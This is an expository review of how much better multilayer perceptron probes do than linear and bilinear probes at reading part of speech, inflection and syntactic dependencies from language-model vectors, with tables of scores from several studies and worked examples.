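# Empirical gaps between linear and multilayer perceptron probes on linguistic tasks

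## Probes, the linguistic tasks and how the gap is measured

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from a large body of text. Its internal vectors carry a good deal of grammatical information, even though nobody teaches it what a noun or a subject is. To find out how much, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on those vectors. If the probe can identify a word's part of speech from the vector alone, the vector contains information about parts of speech. According to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the first studies of this kind date from about 2015 and used static word vectors, which give each word form the same vector in every sentence. Later studies probed translation systems and language models.

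The simplest probe is linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with at least one layer between input and output, usually scores somewhat higher on the same vectors. Researchers disagree about how much higher and why, because the extra accuracy may come from information that a linear probe cannot use, from the MLP's greater capacity to memorize words, or from the way the researcher fitted the two probes.

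### How a probe is trained

A language model passes a sentence through a stack of layers. At each layer, every word has a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called its representation at that layer. The next layer computes new vectors from these, mixing in information from the surrounding words. The vectors for "bank" in "river bank" and "savings bank" may start out the same and differ more with each layer.

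Much of the early evidence comes from ELMo, a 2018 model that builds a vector from each word's spelling and passes it through two recurrent layers, which read the words in order, once in each direction. Its vectors have 1,024 entries. BERT, from the same year, is a transformer, a network in which each position draws directly on the other positions. It has either 12 layers with 768 entries per vector or 24 layers with 1,024. Transformers often split a word into fragments, so the researcher must choose which fragment represents the word. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) uses the last one.

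Training a probe requires a corpus with a label for each word. The researcher runs the sentences through the language model, stores the vectors from one layer, and trains the probe to predict the labels from them. The language model stays frozen during training, since otherwise it could learn the task itself and the result would no longer describe the original vectors. The score is the share of words that the probe labels correctly in sentences it did not see in training. Even a perfect score does not show that the language model uses the information the probe extracts, a limitation that Belinkov stresses.

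### Linear and MLP probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give the probes in the form that follows. Let h be the vector of a word. The linear probe computes

softmax(Ah + b)

where the matrix A has one row of weights for each label and b adds a constant to each label's score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. An MLP with one hidden layer, or MLP-1, computes

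softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

and an MLP with two hidden layers, or MLP-2, computes

softmax(W₃ g(W₂ g(W₁h)))

with the constants left out for brevity. The function g, here the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Without it the matrices W₂ and W₁ would multiply out to a single matrix, and the MLP would be a linear probe again.

With g, a probe can separate some labels that a linear probe cannot. Suppose two entries of the vector, x and y, are each either 1 or −1, and the label depends on whether they agree. No weighted sum of x and y separates the two labels, but two hidden units can, because g(x + y) + g(−x − y) equals 2 when the entries agree and 0 when they differ.

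The probes also differ greatly in size. For vectors of 1,024 entries and the 45 part-of-speech tags in Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the linear probe has 45 × 1,024 weights and 45 constants, about 46,000 parameters. An MLP-1 with 1,000 hidden units has about 1.07 million, 23 times as many, and a second hidden layer of the same width brings the count to about 2.07 million. But a nonlinear probe can also be smaller than a linear one. An MLP-1 with 10 hidden units has fewer than 11,000 parameters, under a quarter of the linear probe's, and its decision boundaries can still be curved.

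A wide enough MLP can also reproduce any linear probe, since g(s) − g(−s) = s for every score s. Two hidden units per tag are enough, so 90 suffice for 45 tags. If an MLP with 1,000 hidden units does worse than a linear probe on new sentences, the cause must be its training. Either it fitted chance patterns in the training data, or the optimization stopped at a poor solution.

Studies differ in these details and in what they call them. Li and Subramani's linear probe is a ridge regression, which fits labels coded as zeros and ones by least squares, with a penalty on large weights. It can be solved exactly with one formula. They compare it with an MLP that has one hidden layer of 64 units, which they call a two-layer MLP and which is an MLP-1 in the terms used here. Only the MLP ends in a softmax, so the two probes differ in fitting method as well as nonlinearity.

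### The tasks

The tasks come from traditional computational linguistics. The sentence "Mary pushed John" can carry the labels for all of them.

| Word | Part of speech | Head | Dependency label | Semantic role | Entity type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | proper noun (NNP) | pushed | subject (nsubj) | agent (ARG0) | person |
| pushed | past-tense verb (VBD) | none | root | none (it is the predicate) | none |
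| John | proper noun (NNP) | pushed | object (obj) | patient (ARG1) | person |

A dependency parse links each word to its head, the word it depends on, and names the relation between them. Semantic roles record who did what to whom. The two often coincide, but in "John was pushed by Mary" John is the grammatical subject and also the patient, the one acted on. Part of speech and entity type concern one word or phrase, while dependencies and roles concern a pair. A linear probe handles pairs poorly because its weighted sum adds a separate contribution from each word and cannot represent how the two fit together. Hewitt and Liang therefore use a bilinear probe, which scores a pair by multiplying the two vectors together with a matrix between them. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) keeps the linear probe but adds the entry-by-entry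 product of the two vectors to its input.

"Dependency" can mean several tasks. In Hewitt and Liang's version, the probe predicts which word in the sentence is a given word's head. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the probe takes two words and predicts whether a dependency links them. The data has one false pair for each true one, so chance accuracy is 50%. In another, the probe takes a linked pair and predicts the relation.

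Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, brought most of these tasks into one format, edge probing. Each example consists of a sentence, one or two spans of words in it, and a label. For the role of Mary, the spans are "pushed" and "Mary" and the label is ARG0. For an entity there is one span, "Mary", and the label is person. The correct spans come with the example, so the probe never has to find them. It proceeds as follows:

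1. A learned matrix reduces each word's vector to 256 entries.
2. Within each span, the probe computes a weight for every word and takes the weighted sum of the vectors, which gives one vector per span whatever its length.
3. It joins the span vectors end to end and passes them through an MLP.
4. For each possible label it outputs a separate probability that the label applies.

The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors. Its performance is measured by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that the probe predicted).

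Tenney and colleagues used an MLP throughout, so their scores cover only the MLP side of the comparison. Even with a linear last step, their probe would be nonlinear for any span of more than one word, because the word weights in step 2 depend on the vectors. This affects entity names and role arguments, which are often phrases, but not part of speech or dependencies.

Their data show how unequal the tasks are in size:

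| Task | Corpus | Labels | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | OntoNotes 5.0 | 48 | 2.1 million |
| Dependency label | English Web Treebank | 49 | 204,000 |
| Semantic role | OntoNotes 5.0 | 66 | 599,000 |
| Entity type | OntoNotes 5.0 | 18 | 128,000 |

The English Web Treebank is part of Universal Dependencies, a collection of parsed corpora in many languages. Li and Subramani also take their Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish data from this collection. Hewitt and Liang use the Penn Treebank, an older parsed corpus of English with about 40,000 training sentences. For entities, Liu and colleagues use data from the CoNLL 2003 competition.

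### Measuring the gap

The accuracy gap is the MLP probe's accuracy minus the linear probe's, or the bilinear probe's for pairs, on the same task and the same vectors. Where a study reports F1, the gap is a difference in F1. The task and vectors must match strictly. On entities, for example, a linear probe on ELMo scores 82.9 in Liu and colleagues, and an MLP on ELMo scores 95.6 in Tenney and colleagues. The difference of almost 13 points provides next to no evidence about the two kinds of probe, because the linear probe had to find where each name begins and ends while the MLP was given the boundaries, and the two studies used different corpora.

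Points of accuracy can mislead in another way. On part of speech, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reaches 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and their MLP-1 reaches 97.3%. The gap of 0.1 points looks like nothing, but only 2.8 points were left to gain. A fairer figure sets the gap against the errors that the linear probe still makes:

share of errors removed = (MLP accuracy − linear accuracy) / (100 − linear accuracy)

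Here the gain removes 0.1 / 2.8, or about 4%, of the remaining errors. That is still small, but a one-point gain from the same starting accuracy would have removed 36% of them, while a one-point gain from 60% would remove only 2.5%. Tenney and colleagues report both the gain in points and the share of remaining error removed when they compare ELMo's full vectors with its context-free bottom layer. Context adds 6.3 points on part of speech and 16.0 on semantic roles, so semantic roles seem to benefit far more, but the shares of remaining error removed are similar, at 66% and 62%.

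The relative figure magnifies noise when few errors remain. Because of rounding, the true gap between reported accuracies of 97.2 and 97.3 could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.2 points, or up to 7% of the errors. The two figures are therefore best reported together. Neither distinguishes grammar from memorized words, so Hewitt and Liang also report selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the linguistic task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels.

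### Why researchers chose different probes

Several early studies chose MLPs because a vector might store a property in a form that no weighted sum can recover. In *Investigating Language Universal and Specific Properties in Word Embeddings*, Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016) trained an MLP with four hidden layers to predict part of speech from 64-dimensional static word vectors in 30 languages. They report in a footnote that the MLP significantly outperformed a linear map in every language. They trained on 90% of the words and tested on the other 10%, so the MLP cannot have won by memorizing the test words. They omitted the linear results for lack of space, so the size of the gap is unknown.

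In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues probed translation systems with an MLP-1, reasoning that a nonlinear classifier should be able to extract the useful information if the vectors are good. They report in a footnote that a linear classifier gave similar trends but lower results overall. Belinkov later explained that "similar trends" means both probes rank the representations in the same order. That is reassuring enough for a study that asks which layer or system encodes more morphology, but it doesn't give the size of the gap. Belinkov and colleagues credit Qian and colleagues with the same finding, and Hewitt and Liang repeat the attribution, but Qian and colleagues' 2016 footnote mentions only the MLP's advantage, not the trends.

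Numbers for both probes appear in Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, who probed vectors that stand for whole sentences. They built training sets of 100,000 sentences per task so that they could train MLPs, in case the vectors encoded the properties nonlinearly, and put results for logistic regression, a linear probe, in an appendix. These are some of the scores for one of their better encoders, trained to translate English into French, with the last two columns worked out from them:

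| Task | Linear | MLP | Gap in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the parse tree | 45.7 | 51.7 | 6.0 | 11% |
| Detecting two swapped clauses | 71.8 | 75.4 | 3.6 | 13% |
| Detecting a replaced word | 69.9 | 73.2 | 3.3 | 11% |
| Singular or plural object | 86.3 | 89.1 | 2.8 | 20% |
| Singular or plural subject | 88.1 | 90.3 | 2.2 | 18% |
| Tense of the main verb | 87.8 | 89.5 | 1.7 | 14% |

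Conneau and colleagues concluded that a linear probe can extract most of the properties, and noted that the MLP gained more than three points only on the tasks that arguably need the subtlest knowledge of language. That pattern disappears when the gain is measured by errors removed, and the largest gain is then in telling singular from plural. But the labels for number came from an automatic parser, and when one of the researchers checked 200 sentences, the object labels were right in only 86.5% of them. The MLP agrees with the parser more often than the parser was right in that sample, so part of its gain may come from learning the parser's mistakes, although 200 sentences are too few to settle it.

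Other researchers wanted a probe that could do little by itself. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes as a tool for studying what each layer of a network contributes, and Liu and colleagues chose a linear probe to see what can be "easily" extracted. The argument for a simple probe is that a vector may preserve everything about the sentence, in which case, as Hewitt and Liang point out, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. High accuracy then reflects the probe's learning as much as the vector's contents. But a simple probe's failures are ambiguous. When their linear probes fell short on entities and some other tasks, Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the information was missing or the probe was too weak, so they had to train larger probes to find out.

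To a large extent, the two camps were asking different questions. According to Belinkov, Pimentel and colleagues hold that researchers should use the strongest available probe to measure how much information a vector contains about a property. A weak probe is the better choice for finding out what information can be read off easily. Researchers still pursue both aims. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses a simple probe, built on the difference between two average vectors, to see how much can be read off directly. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), which predicts language learners' proficiency from their essays, fits an MLP alongside its linear probes in case the vectors encode proficiency nonlinearly.

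## Gaps on part-of-speech tagging and inflection

Part of speech and inflection are properties of individual words, and most studies find that an MLP probe predicts them little better than a linear probe does. The scores are close enough that small training choices can change the result, and both probes score so high on part of speech that a real difference could easily go unnoticed.

### Part-of-speech tags in English

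The main figures come from Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo's first layer, which they repeated under several settings. The last two columns, calculated from their accuracies, compare the MLP-1 with the linear probe.

| Setting | Linear | MLP-1 | MLP-2 | Gap in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 97.2 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 0.1 | 4% |
| With dropout | 97.1 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 0.4 | 14% |
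| Narrow probes | 97.0 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 0.2 | 7% |

The MLPs have 1,000 units in each hidden layer by default. Their 0.1-point lead equals about 40 words in a development set of about 40,000, and adding a second hidden layer brings no further gain.

Dropout, a common guard against overfitting, widens the gap to 0.4 points. It sets a random 40% of the numbers entering a layer to zero during training, which improves the MLPs and makes the linear probe slightly worse. When each probe uses its better setting, the MLP-1 still leads by 0.3 points and removes 11% of the linear probe's errors. The default figure of 0.1 therefore understates what an MLP can get out of these vectors. But Hewitt and Liang do not report the spread over repeated runs, so a difference of a tenth of a point is weak evidence.

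The most surprising number is the linear probe's 97.0 in the bottom row. For this setting, Hewitt and Liang restricted the weight matrix A to rank 10 by writing it as a product LR, where R reduces the vector's 1,024 entries to ten weighted sums and L scores all 45 tags from those sums. This probe has less than a quarter of the full linear probe's parameters and loses only 0.2 points. Almost everything a linear probe can extract about the 45 tags therefore lies in ten directions of the vector.

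An MLP-1 with ten hidden units is nearly the same probe with a ReLU between the two steps. If the MLP-1 in the bottom row has that width, the ReLU adds about 0.2 points, but Hewitt and Liang give the width as 10 in one place and 45 in another.

Liu and colleagues trained only linear probes on this task, but they covered more models. For each model they report the best layer:

| Vectors | Penn Treebank | English Web Treebank |
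|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 97.26 | 95.61 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 96.95 | 95.21 |
| BERT, 24 layers | 96.73 | 95.80 |
| GPT | 93.82 | 91.28 |
| GloVe (static word vectors) | 90.49 | 83.93 |
| Best earlier tagger without pretrained contextual vectors | 97.96 | 95.82 |

On the web treebank, a linear probe on the larger BERT comes within 0.02 points of a purpose-built tagger. A linear probe on OpenAI's original GPT scores much lower, which Liu and colleagues attribute mainly to the model reading from left to right. That explanation fits the task. In "rental equipment", GPT computes the vector for "rental" before it reaches "equipment", so the vector cannot reflect the noun that follows, and no probe could recover it. It is unknown whether an MLP would recover anything else from GPT's vectors, because Liu and colleagues tried MLPs on only four tasks, and part-of-speech tagging was not one of them.

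*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses only linear probes to read part of speech and other labels from the Pythia models. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) measures how accurately linear probes identify nouns, verbs and adjectives before and after a language model is trained further. At layer 32, accuracy rises by about 1.5 to 1.8 points. A linear probe alone cannot show whether the vectors now contain more information about part of speech or the same information in a more linear form. Training an MLP on the same vectors would help distinguish the two. If the MLP's accuracy stayed level while the linear probe's caught up, a change in form would be the more likely explanation.

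### Which words the probes get wrong

A net gap of 0.1 points can hide larger differences that cancel out. To look for them, Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLP-1 probes with the default settings, pooled the errors for each type of probe, and inspected by hand which tags the probes confused.

The MLPs did slightly better than the linear probes on many tags, but most of their advantage came from adjectives before nouns. For example, the treebank tags "rental" in "rental equipment" as an adjective, but the linear probes labeled it a noun. The mistake is understandable because English also puts nouns before nouns, as in "pizza oven", and the two constructions differ only slightly.

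The linear probes were better on proper names. The MLPs often tagged singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." or the company name "Dataproducts", as plural proper nouns (NNPS). Since the MLPs were still more accurate overall, they must have gained more than 0.1 points on other words.

Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP separately detects that the word looks plural and that it is a proper noun, then combines these cues into a tag. If so, the error comes from the probe, and the MLP may get some of its correct answers by combining cues in the same way. Hewitt's blog post on the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, calls this the probe confounder problem and illustrates it with an invented language. The language has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, but the model's representation takes only two values and doesn't distinguish R from S. If the representation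 also reveals which word it belongs to, a probe can memorize which words are R and which are S, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model distinguishes them.

The explanation is plausible, but Hewitt and Liang did not test it, and combining two cues does not in itself require a hidden layer. Let p be 1 for a proper noun and −1 for a common noun, and let s be 1 for a word that looks plural and −1 for one that does not. A linear probe can score the four noun tags as follows:

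- plural proper noun (NNPS): p + s
- singular proper noun (NNP): p − s
- plural common noun (NNS): −p + s
- singular common noun (NN): −p − s

The matching tag gets the highest score for every combination of the cues, so a linear probe could mislabel "Systems" in the same way. An MLP can also give a combination a score that differs from the sum of its parts. This may still matter, because real vectors express such cues by degrees and among many others. Settling the question would require varying the two cues separately and measuring how each probe responds.

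### Case, gender, number and tense

English words change little in form, so tests of inflection draw on other languages. *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) has the broadest comparison, with 247 tasks in 42 languages. Each task covers one feature of one part of speech, such as the tense of English verbs or the case of Hungarian nouns, which has 18 values in their data. Each has 2,000 training sentences and 200 test sentences, with one target word per sentence. No target word appears in both sets, so memorizing each word's label does not help. The tasks include rare words and ambiguous ones like "read", whose tense depends on context.

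Acs and colleagues probed multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, two transformers trained on about a hundred languages. Their standard probe is an MLP-1 with 50 hidden units, applied to a weighted average of all the layers. It reaches an average of 90.4% on multilingual BERT and 91.8% on XLM-RoBERTa. They then tried four variants:

- the same probe without the ReLU, which makes it linear but leaves its size unchanged
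- a linear probe with no hidden layer at all
- an MLP-1 with 100 hidden units
- an MLP-2

Averaged over all tasks, every variant scored within 0.25 points of the standard probe. The linear probes fall eight to ten points short of a perfect score, so the nonlinearity removes at most about 3% of their errors. The first variant differs from the standard probe only in the ReLU, which makes this an unusually clean comparison. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

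This comparison has two weaknesses. Acs and colleagues report only an average over 247 tasks, which could hide gains on some and losses on others. The small training sets may also favor linear probes, since 2,000 examples might not be enough for an MLP to learn a nonlinear rule. On one of the harder tasks, the case of Arabic adjectives, the standard MLP scores 65.8% with multilingual BERT and 72.2% with XLM-RoBERTa, while Stanza, a toolkit built for grammatical analysis, scores 81.6%. The sentences evidently contain information that the probe fails to extract. That information may be missing from the vectors, or present in a form that neither probe can learn from so few examples.

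Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024), in *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models*, took 43 tasks in 17 languages from the same collection. They wanted to compare mT5, which splits words into fragments, with ByT5, a sister model that reads text byte by byte. An appendix gives the average accuracy of both kinds of probe:

| Model | Linear | MLP | Gap in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
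| mT5 | 80.37 | 82.57 | 2.20 | 11% |
| ByT5 | 80.61 | 82.86 | 2.25 | 12% |

Dang and colleagues see "no considerable differences" here and conclude that linear probes perform equally well. But a gap of two points, averaged over 43 tasks, is not negligible, and it is about nine times the largest difference that Acs and colleagues found. The choice of vector for a word that the model has split into pieces had a larger effect. Using the last piece instead of averaging the pieces raised the MLP's accuracy by 6.5 to 7.3 points.

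The gap may not be real, because some of the individual scores look broken. For the gender of Russian nouns, a choice among three, the MLP scores 8.5% on mT5 and 83.0% on ByT5. For Russian tense, it scores 92.5% on mT5 and 9.6% on ByT5. Acs and colleagues built the tasks so that no label is more than three times as common as another, so even a probe that always guessed the rarest of three labels should score around 14%. Scores below that suggest a fault in the run or the labels rather than missing information.

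Dang and colleagues ran each experiment once, and a single task that moves from 8.5% to 83.0% shifts the average by 1.7 points. One or two failures that affected the linear probe but not the MLP would be enough to produce the gap. However, the gap is almost the same in both models, which would be a coincidence if chance failures had caused it. For now, the comparison by Acs and colleagues deserves more weight, though it concerns different models.

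*A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021) shows how the design of a study can create a gap. Its probes predict grammatical features from the sixth layer of multilingual BERT. One linear probe and one MLP-1 with 128 hidden units each had to handle all the languages together, while further linear probes handled one language each. The scores are F1, in points:

| Language | Linear, shared | MLP-1, shared | Linear, one per language |
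|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 91 | 94 | 95 |
| Croatian | 87 | 91 | 92 |
| Finnish | 83 | 87 | 87 |
| Hebrew | 84 | 87 | 87 |
| Spanish | 93 | 96 | 97 |
| Turkish | 76 | 82 | 83 |

The shared MLP beats the shared linear probe by three to six points, and in Turkish it makes a quarter fewer errors. But linear probes trained on a single language do at least as well as the shared MLP in every language, so a weighted sum is enough within each one. Apparently the weights that work for Turkish differ from those that work for Spanish. A shared linear probe must use one compromise set of weights for all the languages, whereas an MLP can adjust its computation based on features that indicate the language. With only 16 hidden units, the shared MLP did worse than the shared linear probe in all six languages.

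The accuracies and F1 scores above include any gains from memorizing words. Selectivity corrects for this, and the shared linear probe in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* had higher selectivity than the shared MLPs. Li and Subramani also correct for memorization and find a gap near or below zero for inflection in English and most other languages they tested, with Turkish as a partial exception.

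The MLP compares more favorably on other measures. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2021) compares probes by their Bayesian evidence, the probability a probe gives to the observed labels, averaged over all the weights it might have had before training. Evidence is low if a probe is too simple to fit the labels well with any weights, or so flexible that it spreads its probability over many other labelings. It is highest for the simplest probe that explains the data.

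Immer and colleagues applied this to part of speech, tense, number and case in six languages, using multilingual BERT and fastText, a set of static word vectors. The probe with the highest evidence usually had one or two hidden layers, and they conclude that simplicity alone is not a good reason to pick a linear probe. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) also reports that MLPs outperform a linear probe in normalized mutual information, a measure of how much the probe reduces uncertainty about the label. The difference between one hidden layer and two was negligible.

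These findings are compatible with a small accuracy gap. Both measures depend on the probabilities a probe assigns, while accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability. If a probe assigns the correct tag a probability of 99% instead of 60%, its evidence is higher but its accuracy is the same. Immer and colleagues also found that a linear probe for German part of speech overfits when the penalty on large weights is too weak, so a poorly fitted linear probe can make a gap look larger than it is.

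### The ceiling effect

Part-of-speech tests leave little room for a gap between the probes, so the small gaps there are weak evidence that labels of single words are linearly available, meaning that a weighted sum can read them off and a hidden layer adds nothing. A linear probe at 97.2% can trail by at most 2.8 points, and the practical limit is lower. Taggers have long been stuck near this accuracy. The title of Manning (2011), *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%: Is It Time for Some Linguistics?*, already has 97% as the starting point.

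The best earlier tagger listed by Liu and colleagues reached 97.96%. If that is roughly what good methods could achieve, a linear probe at 97.2% had less than 0.8 points to gain. The MLP's default advantage of 0.1 points is about an eighth of that, and its advantage of 0.4 points with dropout is nearly half of the room left in that setting. These fractions are rough because the scores come from different studies, but a gap that looks trivial on a 100-point scale may be a fair share of the possible improvement.

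In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) tagged words by looking them up in a dictionary built from the training labels, without a language model, and got 86% right in English and Basque, 87% in Finnish, 83% in Turkish and 72% in Marathi. For each language and type of vector, they also trained 50 probes with zero to five hidden layers, and found that simple probes did as well as complex ones. They take this as a sign that part-of-speech labeling is too easy to be informative, and propose full dependency parsing as a harder test.

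Their objection does not affect the claim that most information about part of speech is linearly available, which rests on the linear probe's own accuracy. That accuracy is far above what word identity alone provides. On the Penn Treebank, a linear probe scores 90.49% with GloVe's static vectors and 97.26% with ELMo's, so changing the vectors removes 71% of the errors without any hidden layer. The ceiling does make it hard to tell whether the vectors contain, in nonlinear form, the information needed for the last two or three points.

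The objection is best tested on tasks where probes have more room to improve. For inflection, the results of Acs and colleagues are fairly good evidence against it, since their probes had eight to ten points to gain and the MLP gained almost nothing on average. There is less evidence on part-of-speech tagging. On ELMo's second layer, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scores 96.6% and the MLP-1 scores 97.0%. The MLP-1 therefore removes 12% of the errors, three times the share it removes on the first layer.

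A better test would score both probes only on rare tags and ambiguous words. If the MLP's extra correct answers all fell among the 14% of English words that a dictionary lookup gets wrong, an overall gap of 0.1 points would be a gap of 0.7 points on those words, and an overall gap of 0.4 points would be almost three points. Hewitt and Liang's error analysis suggests that the differences between the probes are somewhat concentrated in such cases, since those they describe involve adjectives that look like nouns and the uncommon tag for plural proper names. But they do not report accuracy for each tag, and Acs and colleagues do not separate ambiguous words from the rest.

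*A Challenging Data Set for Evaluating Part-of-Speech Taggers* (2024) describes suitable test data. Each sentence comes from Wiktionary and has one tagged word, which at least one of four standard taggers gets wrong. Many of the sentences are quite straightforward for a human reader. A linear probe and an MLP trained on the same vectors and scored on those words would have far more room to differ than they do at 97% accuracy.

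## Gaps on syntactic dependencies

On dependencies, the MLP's lead grows from tenths of a point to whole points. When a probe has to find a word's head from ELMo's vectors, an MLP beats a bilinear probe by three to five points and makes 30% to 45% fewer errors. The comparison uses a bilinear probe because an ordinary linear probe cannot do the task at all. This gap is harder to interpret than a gap on single words because the two probes combine a pair of words in different ways.

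### Why a linear probe cannot find a head

To find the head of word i, a probe gives every word j in the sentence a score and passes the scores through a softmax. The obvious linear probe joins the two vectors end to end and takes a weighted sum of all the entries:

s(i, j) = u·h_j + v·h_i

Here u holds the weights for the candidate head and v the weights for the word itself. The second term does not involve j, so it adds the same amount to every candidate's score and drops out of the softmax:

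exp(u·h_j + v·h_i) / Σ_k exp(u·h_k + v·h_i) = exp(u·h_j) / Σ_k exp(u·h_k)

Nothing on the right depends on i. The probe picks the same head for every word in the sentence.

In "Old dogs slept", "old" depends on "dogs", "dogs" depends on "slept", and "slept" is the root. Suppose u·h_j is 0 for "old", 1 for "dogs" and 2 for "slept", and v·h_i is 3 for "old" and 5 for "dogs".

| Candidate head | Score as head of "old" | Score as head of "dogs" | Probability in both cases |
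|---|---|---|---|
| old | 3 | 5 | 9% |
| dogs | 4 | 6 | 24% |
| slept | 5 | 7 | 67% |

The probe attaches both words to "slept" and gets one of the two right. No other choice of u and v does better. The flaw would go unnoticed in "Mary pushed John", where both nouns depend on the verb.

The bilinear probe scores a pair by h_jᵀAh_i, a weighted sum of every product of one entry of h_j with one entry of h_i. Suppose each vector has three entries, equal to 1 or 0, that mark adjectives, nouns and verbs. If A has a 1 where a noun candidate meets an adjective, a 1 where a verb candidate meets a noun, and zeros elsewhere, the score is

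s(i, j) = noun_j × adjective_i + verb_j × noun_i

Only "dogs" scores 1 as the head of "old", and only "slept" scores 1 as the head of "dogs". The product Ah_i gives each word i its own set of weights, so the highest-scoring head can differ between words.

The MLP receives the joined vectors, just as the failed linear probe does, but its hidden units can respond to combinations. With g again standing for the ReLU, two units are enough here:

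s(i, j) = g(noun_j + adjective_i − 1) + g(verb_j + noun_i − 1)

Each unit is positive only when both of its features are present, so the scores are the same as the bilinear probe's.

The entry-by-entry product that Liu and colleagues add to their linear probe's input also solves the problem. It amounts to a bilinear probe whose matrix A has weights only on its diagonal, so each entry of one vector can interact only with the entry at the same position in the other.

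### Bilinear and MLP probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang compared the bilinear probe with both MLPs on ELMo's first layer. They converted the Penn Treebank to Stanford Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme, and left the root of each sentence out of the evaluation. The probes chose each word's head separately, and the choices did not have to form a tree. The gaps and shares of errors removed in this table follow from their accuracies:

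| Setting | Bilinear | MLP-1 | MLP-2 | MLP-1 gap | MLP-2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 89.0 | 92.3 | 93.9 | 3.3 (30% of errors) | 4.9 (45%) |
| With 0.4 dropout | 90.4 | 93.8 | 94.7 | 3.4 (35% of errors) | 4.3 (45%) |

These gaps are far larger than those on part of speech, both in points and in errors removed. The second hidden layer, which gave no gain on part of speech, adds 1.6 points by default and 0.9 with dropout. Dropout helps the bilinear probe about as much as it helps the MLP-1, so the MLP-1's lead barely changes.

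Hewitt and Liang also report a second set of scores for the same layer and default settings, in which the bilinear probe reaches 89.7% and the MLP-1 92.5%, a gap of 2.8 points instead of 3.3. Differences of half a point in this experiment are therefore weak evidence that one probe is better, but a lead of around three points is much larger than that.

Parameter count is also a weaker explanation for the gap here than on part of speech, where the MLP-1 had 23 times as many parameters as the linear probe. For pairs of ELMo vectors, a full matrix A has about 1.05 million weights, and an MLP-1 with 1,000 hidden units has about 2.05 million, roughly twice as many.

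Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function cannot access some of the information about syntactic trees in ELMo, and that an MLP may be the better choice for extracting it. Their results support the first conclusion, at least for the bilinear probes they trained. It is less clear what kind of information these probes miss.

### The encoding or the form of the probe

For single words, a wide enough MLP can reproduce any linear probe exactly, so a gap measures what the hidden layer adds. This does not hold for pairs, because a ReLU network is piecewise linear and can only approximate a product of two entries, while a bilinear probe's matrix A may combine a million such products. Each probe can therefore compute functions that the other cannot compute exactly. With one choice of settings, tuned for selectivity, Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe narrowly beats their MLP-1.

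Word order illustrates how much depends on the match between probe and vector. Heads tend to be close to their dependents, so a good probe should favor nearby candidates. Suppose one entry of each vector holds the word's position p in the sentence. A natural score is

−(p_i − p_j)² = −p_i² + 2p_i p_j − p_j²

The first term cancels in the softmax, and the second is a product that the bilinear probe can compute. The probe cannot compute the third, because it never multiplies an entry of the candidate by itself. With the product alone, it would always score the last word of the sentence highest. An MLP needs only two hidden units to compute the distance, since g(p_i − p_j) + g(p_j − p_i) = |p_i − p_j|.

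Now suppose the vectors encode the same position p as a point on a circle, with entries cos p and sin p, and positions are scaled so that a whole sentence covers less than half a turn. The bilinear probe can then compute cos p_i cos p_j + sin p_i sin p_j, which equals cos(p_i − p_j) and is highest for the nearest words. Both encodings hold the same information, but the bilinear probe can measure nearness only with the second. The example shows that a gap between these two probes depends on both the encoding and the form of the probe. It does not show how ELMo encodes position or that position explains the observed gap.

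Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe also lacks a term for how likely a word is to have any dependents at all, a related handicap that is easier to remove. Verbs, for example, have dependents more often than articles do. Dozat and Manning (2016), in *Deep Biaffine Attention for Neural Dependency Parsing*, included such a term, u·h_j, in their "biaffine" score, h_jᵀAh_i + u·h_j. The bilinear probe can imitate this term if some weighted sum of a vector's entries is nearly constant across words. Hewitt and Liang did not try a biaffine probe, so how much of the gap it would close is unknown.

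Dozat and Manning's results also show that a parser can score heads accurately by multiplying two vectors. They trained a recurrent network together with the component that scores heads. On the Penn Treebank, 95.74% of words received the right head with biaffine scoring applied directly to the network's vectors, and 95.75% when small MLPs first compressed each vector. An MLP on the joined vectors reached only 95.53%, though they had to shrink it to 200 hidden units to fit it into memory. The MLP's advantage disappears when the network can learn vectors that suit the biaffine score. ELMo was not trained with such a score, so its vectors may contain the tree in a form that multiplication does not recover.

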